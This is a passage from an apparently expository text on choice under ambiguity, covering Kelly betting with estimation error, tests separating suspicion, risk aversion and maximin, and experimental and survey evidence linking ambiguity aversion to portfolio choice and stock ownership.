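| Typical error σ | Full Kelly, true chance 0.55 | Half-Kelly, true chance 0.55 | Full Kelly, true chance 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.38% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.42% | 0.36% | −0.04% |
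| 0.05 | 0.12% | 0.30% | −0.25% |
| 0.10 | −0.69% | 0.18% | −1.00% |

An error as large as the edge removes about three-quarters of the growth, and an error of around 1.2 times the edge removes all of it. Aldous and Bruss ask whether gamblers should allow for their own errors, and report that in preliminary work they found it difficult to improve on the formula. In the table, halving the stake improves growth considerably once the errors are as large as the edge but reduces it slightly when they are small, so the gambler has to know roughly how accurate their estimates are.

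Unlike the robust Kelly rule, allowing for error usually reduces the stake without stopping the bet. Suppose the true chances of the bets on offer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gambler's errors have the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is halfway between the gambler's own figure and the average for such bets. If the average is 0.50, a figure of 0.55 becomes 0.525, which still favours a bet. But if the average is 0.45, because other people have already taken the good bets, the same figure becomes 0.50 and the gambler has no reason to play.

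Aldous and Bruss also show that a gambler can lose to a more accurate opponent without any cheating. Two people estimate the chance of an event, agree on a price halfway between their estimates, and bet in proportion to how favourable the price looks. If both estimates are right on average, the first person's expected gain is proportional to the second person's mean squared error minus the first's. The less accurate person therefore loses on average, even though both think the bet is good, so Zeckhauser's advice to compare knowledge applies even to a friendly bet.

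A professional with one probability can also refuse trades over a range of prices to increase profit. In Aldous and Bruss's model, a monopoly bookmaker quotes one price to buyers and another to sellers. Suppose gamblers' estimates are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.75, and the true chance is 0.55. A bookmaker who knows this chance does best by buying the security at 1.97 and selling it at 2.23. A bookmaker whose estimate is 0.55, but with a typical error of 0.05, does best by buying at 1.92 and selling at 2.28. More error widens the gap, even though the bookmaker only maximizes expected profit.

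### Telling the explanations apart

Suspicion, risk aversion or maximin could each explain a single refusal of the coin game. The table shows the choices we would expect after changing one feature of the game. We assume that the risk-averse person refused because the stakes were large, and that the suspicious person has no idea which guess an opponent would expect.

| Change | Suspicious, one probability | Risk-averse, one probability | Maximin |
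|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can know or influence the weighting | Plays | Declines | Declines |
| The stakes fall to pennies | Declines | Plays | Declines |
| A private fair coin picks the guess, and the bettor may withdraw after seeing it | Plays | Declines | Declines |
| The bettor can buy both guesses together | Plays | Plays | Plays |

The first change is the most direct test, but it is hard to make. The experimenter can't rig a bet on tomorrow's weather but, as Chen points out, could have looked up past temperatures. In Chen's own design, the other participants fill each person's urn by choosing between two symbols, so the experimenter has no advantage when people place their bets.

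Ellsberg's questions allow a stricter test of suspicion as an explanation if both concern the same sealed urn and the person sees all four bets before choosing. No single probability fits both of the common choices, so suspicion can explain them only if being asked a question changes the person's opinion of what the urn contains.

The method of payment can spoil this test. Experimenters often pay for one question chosen at random, which recreates Raiffa's plans. A participant who treats that random choice as a hedge has no reason to favour the bets with known odds, even if they strongly dislike ambiguity. Akita and Nakamura cite two experiments, by Baillon and colleagues and by Aoyama and Hanaki, that vary the order of randomization to check for this hedging. Paying for both questions avoids the problem, but then a participant's choice in one can hedge the other. Putting each question to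 different people avoids both problems, but the experiment then compares groups instead of individuals.

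## How people and investors behave when probabilities are unknown

Economists have looked for abstention in laboratory portfolios, experimental markets and household surveys. Their results can show how people choose when they don't know the probabilities, but not how they should choose, because a common choice may still be a mistake.

### Portfolios with one known probability

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, gave 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, 50 investment problems each. In each problem, the subject divided a budget among three accounts by buying tokens in them. A computer then picked one account, and only the tokens in that account counted. Subjects knew that account 2 had a 1/3 chance of being picked and that accounts 1 and 3 had a combined chance of 2/3, but not how the two accounts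 shared it. Token prices changed at random from one problem to the next. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen problem, at $0.50 a token.

This experiment resembles Ellsberg's urn with bets of adjustable size. Holding equal amounts in accounts 1 and 3 is the safe option because it leaves a subject with no exposure to the unknown probabilities. Putting more in account 1 than in account 3 is a bet on account 1. A kinked rule, such as maximin, predicts equal holdings over a range of relative prices, while a smooth rule predicts them at only one relative price, which randomly drawn prices would almost never hit.

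Ahn and colleagues used the alpha-maxmin formula to estimate a kinked rule for each subject. The formula gives a weight of 2α/3 to the smaller of the two ambiguous holdings and 2(1 − α)/3 to the larger. A subject with α above 0.5 keeps the two holdings equal as long as the ratio of account 1's price to account 3's is between (1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α). The table applies this condition to their estimates. The last column gives the probabilities of account 1 paying out that a maximin investor would have to consider plausible to make the same choices.

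| Position among the 154 subjects | α | Relative prices with equal holdings | Plausible chances under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.506 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| 75th percentile | 0.562 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| 90th percentile | 0.632 | 0.58 to 1.72 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 95th percentile | 0.706 | 0.42 to 2.40 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| No subject | 1 | all | 0 to 0.67 |

The median subject starts to bet on the cheaper account when its price is about 2% lower. A subject at the 95th percentile waits until it costs less than half as much. Errors in the estimates probably exaggerate these differences.

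Ahn and colleagues couldn't reject α = 0.5, which is expected utility with equal chances, for 65.6% of subjects. Another 24.7% were significantly ambiguity-averse, and 9.7% were significantly ambiguity-seeking. They rejected α = 1 for every ambiguity-averse subject, but this rules out maximin only for someone who considers every split of the 2/3 probability plausible. Because a narrower range of plausible splits has the same effect on choices as a lower α, the experiment can't distinguish subjects who consider only a narrow range plausible from those who consider a wide range plausible but are only mildly ambiguity-averse.

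The raw choices also suggest a modest role for ambiguity. Ahn and colleagues set aside portfolios that were equal across all three accounts or that left an account almost empty. In 32.4% of the remaining portfolios, accounts 1 and 3 each held between 45% and 55% of their combined tokens. But subjects also balanced account 2 with account 1 in 26.4% of these portfolios, and with account 3 in 28.2%. Ambiguity about how the 2/3 probability is split between accounts 1 and 3 explains perhaps 4 to 6 percentage points of the balancing. Much of the rest could come from ordinary risk aversion or from *pessimism*, a tendency to give the lowest payoffs too much weight even when their probabilities are known. When they added pessimism to the model, the share of significantly ambiguity-averse subjects fell from 24.7% to 10.4%.

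Other experiments have found much more sensitivity to ambiguity. In a 2007 study by Yoram Halevy, only 28 of 142 subjects behaved as if neutral to it. Ahn and colleagues point out that Halevy's method left no room for random errors, so a small mistake could make a neutral subject look averse. Their own test, however, may miss a mild aversion because 50 noisy choices may not be enough to detect it.

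### The same choices without a formula

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the choices of the same 154 subjects without assuming a particular utility function. For each theory, they calculated how far a subject's budgets would have to shrink before the theory could account for all 50 choices. A score of 0.95 means that the subject wasted up to 5% of the budget by the theory's standards.

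The study compared four theories. The strictest is expected utility with three equally likely states. The second also treats the states as equally likely and requires subjects to prefer better chances of higher payoffs, but it doesn't require expected utility. The third is the kinked rule, and the fourth allows any rule that treats the two ambiguous states alike and respects the known probability.

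| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single probability for each state | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Kinked rule | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Better of the two rules above | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Any rule that allows several probabilities | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The kinked rule fitted better for 42.9% of subjects, the single-probability theory fitted better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the other 12.3%. The best-fitting α was slightly above 0.5 on average and below 0.65 for nearly everyone, which again suggests mild ambiguity aversion.

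The 42.9% figure includes subjects for whom the kinked rule was only slightly better, so we can't conclude that 42.9% of people abstain. Choosing the better of the two theories for each subject raised the score by an average of only 0.038 over expected utility. Some cases were much clearer. One subject, who almost always held equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts and a different amount in the third, scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under the kinked rule.

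Another subject kept the two ambiguous holdings close together but didn't make them equal. This subject's score rose from 0.80 to 0.87 under the kinked rule and to 0.95 under the broadest theory. A smooth rule predicts such partial hedging, but Dembo and colleagues didn't test one because it has too many unobserved parts to test without assuming a formula. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people follow a smooth rule.

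Random mistakes don't seem to explain the whole pattern. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who made random choices but fit the single-probability theory as well as the real subjects did. Allowing several probabilities improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, so at least some of the real subjects' departures from the single-probability theory were systematic.

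Paying subjects for one randomly chosen problem might hide some of their ambiguity aversion, because they can use the random choice as a hedge. Dembo and colleagues cite an Ellsberg-type experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Halevy and Chen Li, in which this payment method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. Hedging is harder with 50 different budgets when subjects see each one only after making the previous decision.

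### Traders who refuse ambiguous securities

When some traders in a market refuse to hold a security, others have to hold it. Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, studied what happens to prices and portfolios when traders differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. They argue that while a more risk-averse trader holds less of a risky security, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse trader holds no ambiguous portfolio over a range of prices.

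According to Ahn and colleagues, the most ambiguity-averse traders in the market experiment showed this refusal, and the differences between traders had important effects on prices. Such a refusal is more direct evidence of abstention than a small shift in portfolio weights. But Ahn and colleagues warn that market data are a poor way to measure an individual's attitude, because researchers can't observe what each trader believes. A trader may refuse a security because its probabilities are unknown, or because they suspect the seller knows more.

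### Indecision and the gap between buying and selling prices

People may also decline because they can't rank the options, as Bewley proposed. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports evidence that such incomplete preferences exist and that they come from having several plausible probabilities for an ambiguous event. This evidence supports Bewley's preference rule, but his assumption of inertia needs separate evidence.

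Dembo and colleagues also found signs of incomplete preferences. Of their 154 subjects, 134 contradicted themselves at least once by choosing portfolio A when B was cheaper and later choosing B when A was cheaper. No complete ranking of portfolios can explain both choices. The median subject made four such pairs of choices, but the median was also four in a similar experiment in which 168 subjects knew all the probabilities. Doubt about probabilities therefore can't be the main cause. The contradictions may reflect unclear tastes or mistakes.

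Another possible sign of caution is the gap between the most people will pay for something and the least they will accept to sell it. *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?* (Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk, 2026) proposes finding out why people decline to trade by asking for two more prices: the lowest price at which a person is sure that not buying is better, and the highest at which they are sure that not selling short is better. The table gives all four prices for the running example.

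| Price limit | Maximin investor | Bewley's investor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price at which buying is acceptable | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lowest price at which not buying is surely better | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest price at which shorting is acceptable | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest price at which not shorting is surely better | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both investors decline to trade at a price of 2, but only the maximin investor is sure that this is better than buying or shorting. Asking people about short sales instead of sales of something they already own removes the effect of ownership. It also removes a useful way to tell the two rules apart, because the rules differ on when an owner should sell.

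The usual explanation of the gap is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It can produce a no-trade range even when the probabilities are known. Suppose an investor is certain that the chance of H is 0.55 but gives each unit lost the same weight as two units gained. They buy only at prices below about 1.76 and sell short only at prices above about 2.42, so their no-trade range is nearly the same as the maximin investor's. A refusal to take either side of a bet is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion unless we know how the person behaves when the probabilities are known.

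Loss aversion may not explain most of the gap between the prices people offer as buyers and the prices they ask as sellers. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chapman and colleagues that found at most a weak correlation between the gap and measures of loss aversion. This finding has increased interest in caution as an explanation. On this view, people who are unsure how to value something offer less when buying and ask for more when selling.

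Lewandowski and colleagues' method could show how much of the gap comes from people being unable to rank the options, but it doesn't separate loss aversion from maximin. They define loss aversion broadly enough to include unknown probabilities, and they treat the part of the gap that people are sure about as loss aversion. A maximin investor's whole gap of 0.6 then counts as loss aversion, even though the investor values money linearly.

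### Ambiguity aversion and stock ownership

Many households own no stocks, although standard expected-utility models predict that everyone should own at least a few. Dow and Werlang's no-trade range could explain this if people consider it plausible that stocks return less than cash. But Aboussalah's worst-case investor, with a century of US data, would still borrow to buy stocks. A household that stays out of stocks because of ambiguity must be more doubtful than this investor or know less about past returns.

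Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, tested the explanation on a representative panel of US households in 2012. They asked 3,258 people to choose between two boxes of 100 balls, with a $15 prize for drawing a purple one. One box held 50 purple balls and the other an unknown number. If a person chose the known box, the researchers next offered a known box with fewer purple balls, and if the person chose the unknown box, they offered a known box with more. They continued for up to four rounds, until they had found or closely approximated the known chance of winning that the person considered as good as a draw from the unknown box.

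Dimmock and colleagues measured ambiguity aversion as 50% minus the known chance of winning that a person finds as attractive as the unknown box. Someone indifferent between the unknown box and a 40% chance of winning therefore scores 10 points. Both boxes offer the same prize, so differences in how much people value $15 don't affect the score.

In the first round, 52% of respondents preferred the known box, 38% preferred the unknown one and 10% were indifferent. The popularity of avoiding unknown odds does not justify it, since by the same reasoning the 38% would give considerable support to seeking them out. The average score was only 1.8 points, but scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points.

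Dimmock and colleagues compared these scores with people's stock holdings. An increase of one standard deviation in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 2.0 percentage point lower chance of owning stocks, from a base of 23%. The base excludes stocks held in workplace 401(k) retirement plans, because employees may hold those by default. The same increase was associated with a 4.0 point lower share of financial assets held in stocks, which averaged 51.4% among stockholders.

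These relations are statistically significant, but they explain little of why 77% of respondents owned no stocks. If the relation is linear, removing the average 1.8 points of ambiguity aversion would raise stock ownership by only about 0.2 percentage points. The true relation may be stronger, because some respondents answered inconsistently, and such errors usually make a relation look weaker than it is. On two further questions that checked consistency, 30% gave an inconsistent answer to the first and 14% to the second. Dimmock and colleagues found stronger results among people who answered consistently. The box questions also don't measure how ambiguous a person finds the stock market.

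### Entry costs, distrust and financial knowledge

Entry costs can keep people out of the stock market even when the probabilities are known. Suppose someone with $10,000 would do best to hold half of it in stocks, which return 6% more than cash on average. The expected gain is $300 a year, but the risk of that holding offsets about half of the benefit. A yearly cost of $150 in fees and effort would then make buying stocks pointless. For someone with $1,000, $15 would be enough. If entry costs keep people out, poorer households should therefore be more likely to stay out.

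Dimmock and colleagues controlled for wealth and income, which should remove part of this effect. They also found that more ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own foreign stocks and more likely to own stock in their employer, including among people who already owned stocks. The cost of entering the stock market can't easily explain what people buy once they are in it. Risk aversion can't easily explain these choices either, since a risk-averse investor should want to diversify abroad and avoid tying savings to the company that pays their wages. These findings come from smaller samples of 799 people for foreign stocks and 670 for employer stock.

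Distrust could affect both measures, because someone who suspects that the unknown box contains few purple balls may also suspect that brokers will cheat them. Dimmock and colleagues controlled for answers to a standard question about whether most people can be trusted. They also ran a follow-up survey of 500 people in which half could choose the winning colour. On average, this half valued the unknown box at a 47.9% chance of winning, compared with 45.9% for the others. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction expected if suspicion lowers valuations. The sample was too small to rule out an effect of that size, which is about as large as the average ambiguity aversion in the main survey.

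The box questions don't seem to measure low financial knowledge, since people who answered more financial questions correctly were slightly more ambiguity-averse, as were people with a college education. But ambiguity aversion was more strongly related to stock ownership among people with low financial literacy and among those who rated their own knowledge of the stock market as low. This fits the *competence hypothesis* of Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, which predicts that people avoid unknown probabilities less in areas where they feel knowledgeable.

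An earlier Dutch survey by Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found no significant relation between ambiguity aversion and stock ownership overall, but did find one among people who felt they knew little about future returns. The survey had a smaller sample than the US study and measured ambiguity aversion differently, so it doesn't refute the US result. The relation seems less reliable for the whole population than for people who feel uninformed.

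The financial crisis of 2008–2009 provides another test of the theory, because future returns probably seemed more ambiguous than usual. Among 528 people who had owned stocks before the crisis, 7% actively sold some, and the more ambiguity-averse were significantly more likely to do so. This fits the theory, but only a few dozen people sold. The survey also measured their ambiguity aversion three years later, using questions about coloured balls, though Dimmock and colleagues think it unlikely that selling stocks changed people's answers.

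People's attitudes weren't randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so some unmeasured trait could still influence both which box they chose and how they invested. The results also don't show whether the people who stayed out of stocks would have been better off buying them, which depends on their circumstances and on future returns.

Dimmock and colleagues also used their estimates in Bossaerts and colleagues' market model to see how ambiguity aversion might affect prices. In the model, ambiguity aversion raised the extra return that investors demand for holding stocks. The effect was smaller than it would be if everyone were ambiguity-averse, because some investors seek ambiguity and want the securities that others avoid.
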